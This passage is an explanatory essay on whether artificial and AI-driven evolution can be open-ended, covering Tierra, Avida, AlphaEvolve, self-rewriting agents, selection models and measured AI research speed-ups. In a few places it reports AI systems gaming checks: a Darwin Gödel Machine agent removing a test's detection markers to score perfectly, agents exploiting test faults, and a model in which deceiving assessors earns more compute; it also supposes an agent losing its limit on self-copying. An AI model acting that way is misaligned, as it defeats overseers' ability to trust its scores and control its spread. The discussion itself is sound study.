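Novelty alone is not enough, since a program that counts upwards prints a new number at every step. Packard and colleagues describe a simple model with the same weakness, which endlessly generates new entities that are all statistically alike. A later list of hallmarks therefore requires "interesting" novelty, which is a matter of opinion. To avoid relying on opinion, one study of patents treated a new cluster of industries as interesting if a learning algorithm could detect it in the data.

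### A test against chance

Norman Packard, a physicist, and Mark Bedau, a philosopher, proposed a way to measure adaptation in the early 1990s. Their activity statistics rest on the idea that a useful variant lasts longer than luck would explain:

1. Every component of the system, such as a gene or a type of program, gets a counter.
2. The counter goes up at each time step for as long as the component is present.
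3. A second "shadow" population has the same numbers of births, deaths and mutations, but chance decides which individuals reproduce.
4. The levels that counters usually reach in the shadow population set a threshold. A component of the real population that passes it has probably lasted because it is useful.

If variants in the shadow population rarely last beyond 50 steps, a variant that lasts 400 steps in the real population is probably an adaptation. If 12 variants pass the threshold in the first thousand generations, 5 in the next thousand, then 1 and then none, the system has stalled. If the figures are 12, 11, 13 and 12, and total activity keeps growing, the test classifies the evolution as unbounded.

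In the 1990s Bedau, Packard and their colleagues tested for unbounded evolutionary activity and found it in the fossil record, but not in the artificial worlds they compared with it. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his artificial world, Geb, had passed the test. Passing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers must decide beforehand which kinds of component to count. A major evolutionary transition creates a new kind of component, so the test can miss the most important novelty.

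### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known artificial world is Tierra, which the American ecologist Thomas Ray started in 1990 with one 80-instruction program in a block of computer memory. The program only copied itself into free memory. Its copies took turns on the processor, and when memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that made errors. Random changes to the instructions made the programs vary. Ray set no target, so a program could leave more copies only by copying faster or lasting longer.

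Soon a program of 45 instructions appeared. It had lost its copying routine, but programs in Tierra could run instructions in a neighbour's memory, so it used the neighbour's routine. These parasites multiplied quickly because they had little to copy, until they ran short of hosts. Some hosts then evolved immunity. Others captured a parasite's processor time when it ran their copying routine, and used that time to copy themselves. Programs that needed no host also became more efficient, and the shortest had 22 instructions.

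Nobody designed these strategies, and each one changed the conditions under which the next evolved. This is good evidence that selection without a goal can produce new things. But later runs mostly produced shorter or slightly rearranged versions of what had already appeared. Ray had hoped for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, in which most major groups of animals arose. In the 1990s he spread Tierra over a network of computers to give the programs a richer environment, but no comparable burst of diversity followed.

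### Stepping stones in Avida

Avida, a later, similar world, gives each program its own memory and rewards it with extra processor time for useful calculations. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues used it to study how a complex function can evolve. They rewarded nine logical functions on strings of ones and zeros. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and the hardest, "equals", multiplied it by 32. Equals compares two strings and marks every position where they agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for it by hand had 19 instructions.

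Equals evolved in 23 of the 50 populations in which the researchers also rewarded simpler functions, but in none of the 50 in which they rewarded only equals. The simpler functions helped because programs reused parts of them to perform equals. In one lineage that the team traced mutation by mutation, a harmful mutation came just before the one that produced equals, and equals would not have worked without the harmful one.

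Avida thus shows accumulation, the last of the four steps between brains and open-ended machine evolution, but only for the nine functions it rewarded. A program that performed all nine could gain little except by performing them more efficiently.

### Why artificial worlds run down

A fixed environment is the most obvious cause of stalling. Cisneros (2022) argues in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* that most evolutionary algorithms leave out a crucial part of natural evolution because they score everything by an explicit function. In nature, other organisms make up much of an organism's environment, so each adaptation creates problems and opportunities for others. Tierra had some of this interaction, which is why parasites led to immunity. But its programs could affect one another only through memory, instructions and processor time, and they seem to have run out of new ways to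 exploit these.

A second explanation is that the variants run out. Turney argues that variation, heredity and selection are enough only for a limited kind of evolution. His conditions for open-ended evolution also include the joining and splitting of organisms, and ways to make the parts of a new whole cooperate. For example, bacteria that moved into larger cells became the mitochondria that now supply those cells with energy. The combined cell could then vary in ways that neither partner could have alone. Turney checked his conditions against seven major transitions in biology, seven in human culture, and the origin of language, and they fitted all fifteen. But he chose transitions that had already happened, and he claims only that his conditions make such events possible, so a program could satisfy them all and still stall.

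Artificial worlds may also be too small. In Geb, the complexity of the most complex individual grew only with the logarithm of the world's size, even when Channon also let the creatures have larger brains. Growth like this does not quite stall, but each equal gain requires multiplying the world's size by the same factor. If going from 1,000 places to 10,000 adds five units of complexity, the next five units require 100,000 places and the next five a million.

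Recent work at Harvard gives some support to the argument about scale. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes grid worlds where agents with small neural networks look for food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and their colleagues gave the agents no goal, reward or training data, so the networks changed only through random mutation. Some worlds had more than a million squares and thousands of agents. Where food was far from water, agents with a sense of direction evolved to make long journeys between the two. Better senses also affected whether agents evolved to fight one another. Useful behaviours lasted in large worlds but often vanished by bad luck in small ones.

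So a larger world can keep an adaptation that a smaller one would lose. Adaptations must last if they are to accumulate, but long journeys and fighting are only two behaviours, and the experiments do not show such behaviours building on each other indefinitely. Walsman does not know whether a virtual octopus would need a much larger world or only a better design.

### Language models as a source of mutations

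Random changes usually break a program. A language model that has learned to write code can change many lines at once and leave the program working, which greatly enlarges the set of variants that selection can reach. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies on this. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

1. A person supplies a problem, a starting program, which may be crude, and a second program that scores any solution.
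2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with several others as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes changes to the parent's code.
4. The scoring program tests the result.
5. The new program goes into the database, which keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, so that the search does not narrow too early.

On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best known method that also extends to larger matrices had needed 49. The code that found this method evolved through 15 successive mutations. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the language model it ran on.

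The quality of the mutations matters, since Novikov and colleagues got better results from better language models. But Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, found that runs using only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. The cheaper model's ideas were worse on average but more varied, and some of that variety helped the search.

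Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, usually having it evolve search methods instead of solutions. Each new method started from the best solution so far and had a fixed time to improve it. Methods that searched widely did best early in a run, and later ones made fine adjustments. Progress therefore changed the task, much as one organism's adaptations change the environment of others. But once a run reached the best possible solution, nothing remained to improve. This may have happened in many of the cases where AlphaEvolve only matched the record. This kind of stall differs from Tierra's and ends when AlphaEvolve is given a new problem.

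So far people have supplied the new problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists uses from DNA sequencing to delivery routes and the design of Google's own AI chips. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to state a problem well, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also has trouble when the score used to judge solutions does not rise smoothly as they improve.

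### How much of the progress is new?

A program's score may rise because of a new idea or because of better settings for an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each run made 100 rounds of changes to programs for mathematical or competitive programming tasks.

The typical final program was only six generations from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Most rounds went into branches that did not lead to the final program. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The models mostly adjusted numbers, although bringing in outside code or changing a program's structure was more likely to raise the score.

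Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, using an ordinary tuning method with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the late progress was therefore fine-tuning that needed no evolution.

These runs were short, and longer chains do occur, such as the 15 mutations behind AlphaEvolve's multiplication method. But the runs show that using a language model does not by itself prevent repetition. Although a model can propose almost any program, in practice it returns to the same few changes, including ones already discarded.

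### Agents that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves solutions to a problem while the loop that produces them stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, works on the agent itself. It takes its name from an older proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system works as follows:

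1. An archive begins with one simple coding agent, made of a language model, two tools and the code that connects them.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance and existing offspring lower it, but every agent keeps some chance.
3. The parent studies its own failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent takes a programming test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

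After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults from real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. These improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

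Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, wrote every modification, gains came early and soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. The archive allowed the line that led to the best agent to pass twice through a version that scored worse than its parent. The line that led to equals in Avida also included a version that scored worse than its parent.

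The experiment could not have shown the "open-ended evolution" named in the paper's subtitle, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. The system gained 30 points in 80 rounds, and at that rate it would have reached the maximum after about 133 more. Before that could happen, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

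Later systems have loosened other restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole branch of the family tree instead of by its own score. In another system, Hyperagents, agents can also edit the procedure that produces modifications. Both systems aim to evolve the capacity to evolve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) therefore calls Hyperagents "fully open-ended". That seems too generous, because a system that improves its own way of improving can still run out of improvements if its tasks stay the same.

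### Eight days of AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research, such as training models and improving algorithms. In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 changes and kept the seven that raised a hidden score, which rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four sets of tasks that had not been used to select changes. One of these sets was on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks.

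These gains are real and general, but it is less clear that they would continue. AIDE² accepted seven changes, five in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52. The researchers then started six new runs of 50 steps from the agent of step 47. An evolved agent proposed the changes in three runs and the engineers' agent in the other three. Their final scores averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, almost the same as the original run's final score. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the evolved agent was better at improving agents, and three runs for each were too few to tell. But the similar final scores suggest that this kind of agent was approaching a limit on these tasks, at least with the same language model.

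The final agent also contained useless parts. One rule was meant to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but the rule never changed a choice. It is a remnant, like the knob Butler saw under a pipe bowl. The system also improved its environment. One task's scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the system repaired the script instead of exploiting the fault.

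The language models inside AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the model change too. Copies of one model work as a team on a research task. The same model judges the results and rewrites the instructions for what each copy should do and report. After several rounds, the researchers train the model on records of the best teamwork, and the process repeats with the improved model. Later copies therefore inherit, through the model's weights, what earlier copies discovered.

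After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per word-piece of output on four public research tests. Its accuracy at judging also rose from 73 to 93 per cent, although it had been trained only to solve tasks. But two cycles are too few to show whether the gains last. Lee and colleagues also found that inventing better ways to organise the team held the process back more than judging them did, so the supply of good variants was again the weak point.

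### Can copied minds invent new problems?

| System | What changes | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | self-copying programs | competition for memory and processor time |
| Avida | self-copying programs | copying speed and a list of nine functions |
| AlphaEvolve | programs for a given problem | the user's scoring program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | an agent's code | a programming test |
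| AIDE² | a research agent's code | hidden scores on a fixed set of tasks |
| Lee and colleagues' teams | team instructions and the model's weights | the model's own comparisons on a fixed set of tasks |
| Harvard grid worlds | small neural networks | survival and reproduction |

All four systems with a language model depend on tasks that somebody has fixed in advance. People notice gaps and turn them into problems, and their solutions raise new ones. This is the best argument that copying human cognition will prevent stalling, because a machine that could do the same would renew its own environment, which neither Tierra nor Avida could do.

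There are some signs that language models can create and judge new tasks. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the twelve research tasks from which Lee and colleagues drew their training set. Other researchers use language models to judge which new tasks people would find interesting, because the models learned a good deal about human taste in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting tasks evolve together with agents, so that no single test limits either.

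But writing a task is much easier than recognising one worth solving. In Epoch AI's trials of real research work, the best models of late 2026 reused existing ideas and missed the most important results. Similarly, one of AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions inspired Terence Tao to write a new paper, but Tao was the one who saw what it could lead to. A chain of discoveries that includes people may well be open-ended, as human technology seems to be, but that does not mean machines would keep making discoveries without them.

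A system that sets its own tasks also needs a reason to prefer good ones. Otherwise it may drift towards problems that are easy to solve or that its own judge overrates. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that when the standard of judgement is wrong, more search only brings agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. In nature, organisms that misjudge their surroundings leave fewer offspring, without any such judge. Machines that invent their own problems would need a similar check, such as customers, experiments or rivals.

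Copied cognition therefore addresses only part of the cause of stalling. It supplies large mutations that usually work, which Tierra lacked. It could also supply new problems, but nobody has yet shown a system that keeps doing so without help. More computing power alone may not be enough to prevent a stall, because models readily return to familiar ideas.

### What would show open-endedness

In a convincing experiment, people would start with a population of agents and computing power, then set no tasks or scores and add no newer models. Shadow runs, in which chance decides which agents leave copies, would show how much novelty to expect without selection. Someone outside the system would have to judge what counts as new, so that the agents could not pass the test by rating their own work highly.

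The system would have done better than Tierra if lasting adaptations appeared as often in the tenth month as in the first, and more often than in the shadow runs. Later adaptations should also depend on earlier ones. Researchers could check this by removing an early adaptation and seeing what stops working. Larger populations should progress further than smaller ones, without the sharp rise in resources that further progress required in Geb. No run of finite length can prove that evolution will never stall, but a steady rate of adaptation over several increases in scale would be strong evidence.

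The parts of such an experiment exist separately. The Harvard worlds have no set score, but their agents start with almost no abilities. Agents built on language models, which start with many human abilities, have so far evolved under set scores. One chip can run tens of thousands of the Harvard agents because their networks are tiny. A combined experiment would need far more computing power, because a language model does much more computation for every decision.

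## How fast could such evolution go?

Evolution can keep producing new things and still be very slow. A single useful gene may take thousands of years to spread through a species, and a complex organ depends on many such genes. People who expect machines to evolve much faster usually cite directed variation, meaning that designers can choose changes instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Two mathematical models from 2026 show how much time this could save and when it could fail. AI companies have also begun to report how much of their own research AI agents do, so we can now compare some measured rates with the theory.

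### Why natural selection is slow

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that competition among things that copy themselves is not enough to produce complex adaptations. A gene that gives its carriers 3 per cent more offspring has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, because its first few carriers may easily die without passing it on. If it does spread, Yudkowsky estimates that it takes 768 generations, which fits the usual approximation for a population of 100,000. That is about 19,000 years in humans, at 25 years per generation, and about eleven days in bacteria that divide every twenty minutes.

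A complex adaptation needs many genes that depend on one another, so the early ones must still be intact when the later ones appear. DNA copying is accurate enough for this, with about one error per 100 million letters per generation. At that rate, a gene of 1,000 letters lasts about 100,000 generations, on average, before an error changes it.

Yudkowsky's main example of a process that fails this test is competition between companies. Companies compete, close and occasionally found new companies, but much of a company's character comes from a few leading people, who cannot divide in two. If each new company kept half of what distinguished its parent, a company four generations later would keep only a sixteenth. Selection more than about four generations back would have almost no remaining effect.

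Yudkowsky also uses bits to compare how much selection and design contribute. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a market that kept only the best of 1,024 companies would supply ten bits. A new feature that people design for a company may contain a thousand bits of detail. Bankruptcy then adds a handful more by removing some of the bad designs. On this view, companies are well adapted mainly because people designed them.

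Perfect copying does not guarantee evolution. Yudkowsky discusses microscopic machines that could copy themselves exactly for thousands of generations. Their makers could encrypt the building instructions so that a single error would scramble all of them. Every working machine would then be identical, so the selection term in the Price equation would be close to zero.

AI models inherit far more accurately than companies do, but their lineages are still short. The longest on Hugging Face span nearly forty generations. Over that many generations, a variant with a 3 per cent advantage would grow from 1 per cent of a population to about 3 per cent. Blind selection for small advantages can therefore explain very little of what AI models can do today.

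A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out an exception. If tiny self-copying machines have a separate part that stops them from copying indefinitely, and an error produces one machine without it, that machine's descendants could multiply out of control after a single step of selection, with no new complex adaptation. The same could happen to an AI agent that lost a limit on starting copies of itself. Slow selection limits how fast complex abilities can build up, but not how fast a variant can spread once it exists.

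### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao ask how long a population needs to adapt after its environment changes. They use the growth it loses as a measure of how badly adapted it is.

Suppose a plant can sprout early or late. In nine years out of ten, only the early plants reproduce, but in the tenth a late frost kills them and only the late plants reproduce. Every plant that reproduces leaves two offspring, which inherit its probability of sprouting early. The table shows how three lineages grow over ten years that include one late frost.

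| Probability of sprouting early | Each ordinary year | Frost year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 0 | extinct |
| 0.9 | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | × 39.7 |
| 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

The lineage that always makes the likelier choice grows fastest until the first frost kills it. In the long run the best behaviour is to match the odds, sprouting early with probability 0.9. Growth regret is the difference between the average logarithm of growth under the best behaviour and under the lineage's actual behaviour. If p is the probability that an action succeeds and f is the probability that an individual chooses it, then

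growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With p = 0.9 and f = 0.5, this gives 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368 per generation. Information theorists use the same formula, called relative entropy, to measure how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

A regret of 0.368 means that the ratio of the best lineage to the other grows by a factor of about 1.44 in a typical generation. If the best lineage starts as one plant in a million, that ratio must grow a millionfold for the lineage to make up half of the population. This takes about 38 generations, since the natural logarithm of a million (13.8) divided by 0.368 is 37.5.

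The closer the common type already is to the best behaviour, the longer the better type needs to replace it:

| Behaviour of the common type | Growth regret | Generations until the best type reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 0.0367 | 377 |
| 0.89 | 0.0005 | about 26,000 |

Evolution also takes longer when the best type starts out rare. If it starts as one plant in a trillion, it needs 75 generations instead of 38. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so if no plant has the best behaviour, the population never reaches it.

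### What learning and search add

Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only because better lineages replace worse ones. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learn. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. If that fraction is 10 per cent, about a third of the gap remains after ten generations and a tenth after 22. Ordinary individuals can therefore adapt even if no type already has the best behaviour.

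Agent-directed evolution adds a search to each generation:

1. An agent produces several variants of its own behaviour. Each closes a random fraction of the remaining gap, up to some maximum.
2. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour.
3. That variant learns as before and passes on the result.
4. Natural selection continues to act on the lineages.

Lo and Zhao simulated a change in which the best behaviour moved from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already had the new behaviour. Learning closed 10 per cent of the gap each generation, and a variant could close up to half of it.

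| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

A single variant makes a large difference, but adding nine more saves fewer than four generations. Even on the easiest problems, where one variant could close the whole gap, each additional variant helps less than the one before. On these problems, ten thousand variants increase the rate of adaptation by less than twice as much as a hundred do. If variants cost money, it makes sense to try fewer of them on hard problems, where each can achieve little.

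Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution in the long run only if learning closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the initial regret of the badly adapted lineage. The threshold in the simulation was 7.8 per cent, so learning at 10 per cent was just fast enough. When Lo and Zhao reduced the learning rate to 1 per cent, the population needed 223 generations to remove 99 per cent of the regret, compared with 145 under natural selection alone. Slow learning can delay adaptation because it makes the badly adapted lineage good enough to survive, and the better lineage then no longer outgrows it.

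In the plant example, the threshold is 31 per cent. If the best type started at one in a million, plants that learned at 10 per cent would still be ahead of a population without learning for about the first fifty generations, but would then fall behind.

The simulated speeds could be too high, because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction, whereas many changes to real AI systems make them worse. The speeds could also be too low, because Lo and Zhao keep the power of learning and search constant, so agents never get better at improving themselves. This leaves out the feedback that most predictions of very fast progress depend on.

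Even in this model, much of the machines' advantage comes from shorter generations. At 25 years per generation, 145 generations take about 3,600 years. A developer who released a new version every two months would complete 6.2 generations in about a year. Search and learning account for a factor of 23 in that 3,500-fold difference, and shorter generations account for a factor of 150.

### Faster towards the wrong target

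Lo and Zhao then change one assumption, so that the evaluator and the learning process both aim at a suboptimal behaviour. The agent improves exactly as fast as before by the evaluator's standard, and more variants still speed it up, but its true regret stops falling at the level set by the wrong target.

If the evaluator in the plant example aims at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the agent's lineage approaches 0.7 and then keeps losing 0.116 per generation. Natural selection can correct the mistake only if some other lineage has kept the right behaviour. Starting from one in a million, that lineage would need about 120 generations to reach half of the population. This is three times as long as it would need against the original behaviour of 0.5, because the agent's partial improvement makes its lineage harder to replace.

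Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it. In a case like this, a faster search only finds the flaw in the test sooner.

### Programs that design their successors

Lo and Zhao's model assumes one best behaviour, which populations move towards. Harris drops this assumption, because an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. He imagines a tree that contains every possible program. Branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, and no path leads back. How likely each successor is depends on the program that designs it, while people determine fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get.

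The program with the highest fitness today may not win in the long run in such a tree. Suppose program A and all its descendants have a fitness of 2, while program B has a fitness of 3 but the successors it designs, and all their descendants, have a fitness of only 1.5. After one generation, B's lineage is larger by 3 to 2. After ten, A's has grown 1,024-fold and B's only about 115-fold.

Harris describes this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descent multiplies per generation in the long run. The exponent is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already includes the growth of its best branches. Any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

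Fitness may not rise, because programs in the tree can design successors worse than themselves. Poor heredity can also cancel out high fitness, as in Yudkowsky's argument about companies. If a program has a fitness of 10 but only one in ten of its successors works, its lineage stays the same size. With a fitness of 3 and nine in ten successors working, the lineage grows 2.7-fold per generation.

Harris proves that two kinds of safeguard help. If every program has at least a one-in-ten chance of producing a successor no less fit than itself, average fitness may still rise and fall indefinitely, but its long-run geometric mean cannot drop below a tenth of the highest fitness any program in the tree can reach.

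The stronger safeguard, which Harris calls locking, requires at least one in ten successors to be a copy that can only produce more copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, locking makes the population's average fitness approach the highest reachable value. Locked copies of a good program multiply at full speed because none of their successors are failed designs, so they overtake everything less fit.

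Harris proves that fitness reaches a maximum but not how long this takes. By then, locked copies make up nearly the whole population, so it has almost stopped redesigning itself. The proof also requires a limit on fitness, which the strong claim about endless machine evolution denies. Without a limit, a large share of useless programs can keep appearing no matter how good the best become.

High fitness isn't the same as usefulness. Suppose assessors allocate computing power by points. One assistant earns 6 points for real ability and none by deceiving the assessors, while another earns 5 for ability and 2 by deception. The second gets more descendants. Harris shows that if the points from ability and deception add up, vary independently and have upper limits, a population with locking will approach the maximum of both.

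He suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. Programs could still exploit faults in the tests, as the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments did. The result also depends on deception increasing fitness. If assessors caught most deceivers and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception.

The tree leaves out much that already happens. Harris's programs do not communicate, form alliances, react to what people do, merge, or reuse parts of other programs. But developers on Hugging Face merge models, and agents such as Vaid's copy one another's methods within minutes.

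### What AI companies have measured

Neither mathematical model predicts how many months machine evolution would take. The best evidence for that is how much agents now contribute to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the figure rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

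Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The following breakdown also includes figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories overlap.

| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
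| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that some of the increase may come from changes in the tasks researchers give the agents. Researchers may have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would exaggerate the progress, or they may have started giving better agents harder work, which would hide some of it.

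So far, a huge increase in agent labour at OpenAI has come with only slightly faster progress in its models. In October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. According to the same Russian article, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Epoch's own estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two estimates cover different periods, and research done this autumn will mostly affect later models.

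In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as improving a model's training data, and gave each participant up to 40 hours on one AI chip. A separate coding agent ran every experiment, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. A model that needed 20 hours to reach the best human expert's 40-hour score counted as twice as efficient.

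The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. However, the score that models reach after 40 hours has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Over ten months, these rates amount to a tenfold gain in efficiency, so models reach a given result much faster, but only a 1.6-fold gain in final score.

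The importance of the three-month doubling depends on whether it also holds for research inside the leading companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn put it into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because their tasks are small and easy to score.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on tests imply, and that the gap is widening. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. The data are strong evidence against treating test results as a direct measure of real work, but they do not show that real progress is slow, since success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

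### Bottlenecks

When agents speed up part of a job, the remaining parts take up a larger share of the time. If agents do 80 per cent of research work ten times as fast, the whole job takes 28 per cent of its former time, so research goes 3.6 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to five times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the main limit. In the data up to July, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

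Computing power is another limit, and OpenAI thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Agents can make better use of each chip, but they cannot replace chips entirely. In an OpenAI survey, researchers' median answer was that they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep their agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40 per cent of the team's staff. So the researchers value agents very highly, but they still value other resources.

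Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. With more chips, a team can run more experiments at the same time, but if each round takes a week, there can be only 52 rounds a year, however many agents take part. Lo and Zhao's simulation has the same limit, because extra variants improve each generation by less and less.

Evaluation may be the hardest limit to remove. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the estimate for human researchers is 77 per cent. If the experienced researchers' preferences are right, and each correct choice gains one unit of progress while each wrong choice loses one, then over 100 choices the model would make a net gain of 20 units and a human researcher 54.

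This weakness is harder to see on tasks with clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn concealed the scoring method on four of their tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant. Experts might also have done worse without the score. But research companies rarely have a quick, exact score for what they want. If they speed up the search without improving the evaluation, their situation becomes more like the case in which Lo and Zhao's agents quickly reach the wrong behaviour.

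### Are these rates of evolution?

The rates measured so far mostly describe engineering. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the only successor of GPT-6 Astra, the whole improvement belongs to the copying term of the Price equation, because the lineage had no alternative versions that left fewer descendants. A higher success rate on research tasks shows that agents have become better at producing new variants, but it doesn't measure how strongly selection acts on AI models.

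People also still supply most of the important ideas (in Yudkowsky's terms, most of the bits), but machines have begun to add some. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

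The TasteVal results are consistent with this. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 solutions by AI models and found none with an entirely new component. The models tuned known methods, combined them or modified their parts. The human experts did not invent any new components either, so their absence may partly reflect the tasks and the limited time.

This engineering involves selection. OpenAI's researchers test many possible improvements and build the successful ones into the next main model. But this is more like a person trying out many ideas than a population of competing animals, because the successful ideas all end up in the same model.

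Competition between lineages for computing power is closer to evolution in Harris's sense. OpenAI's September report describes how the company restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August, after early evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while other models received 17.2 per cent more, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction. If computing power determines which models leave successors, people changed the relative fitness of these lineages within days, and slowing one freed computing power for the others.

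## What would be selected: single functions, whole minds, or humans joined to machines?

When a company moves computing power from one line of models to another, it selects between whole models. But selection could also act on smaller or larger units. A single function could spread by itself if many minds rented it, and a company that runs on AI could found others like it. The outcome depends on which of these units reproduces, because selection favours only the traits that help that unit leave more copies.

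### Minds that give away their parts

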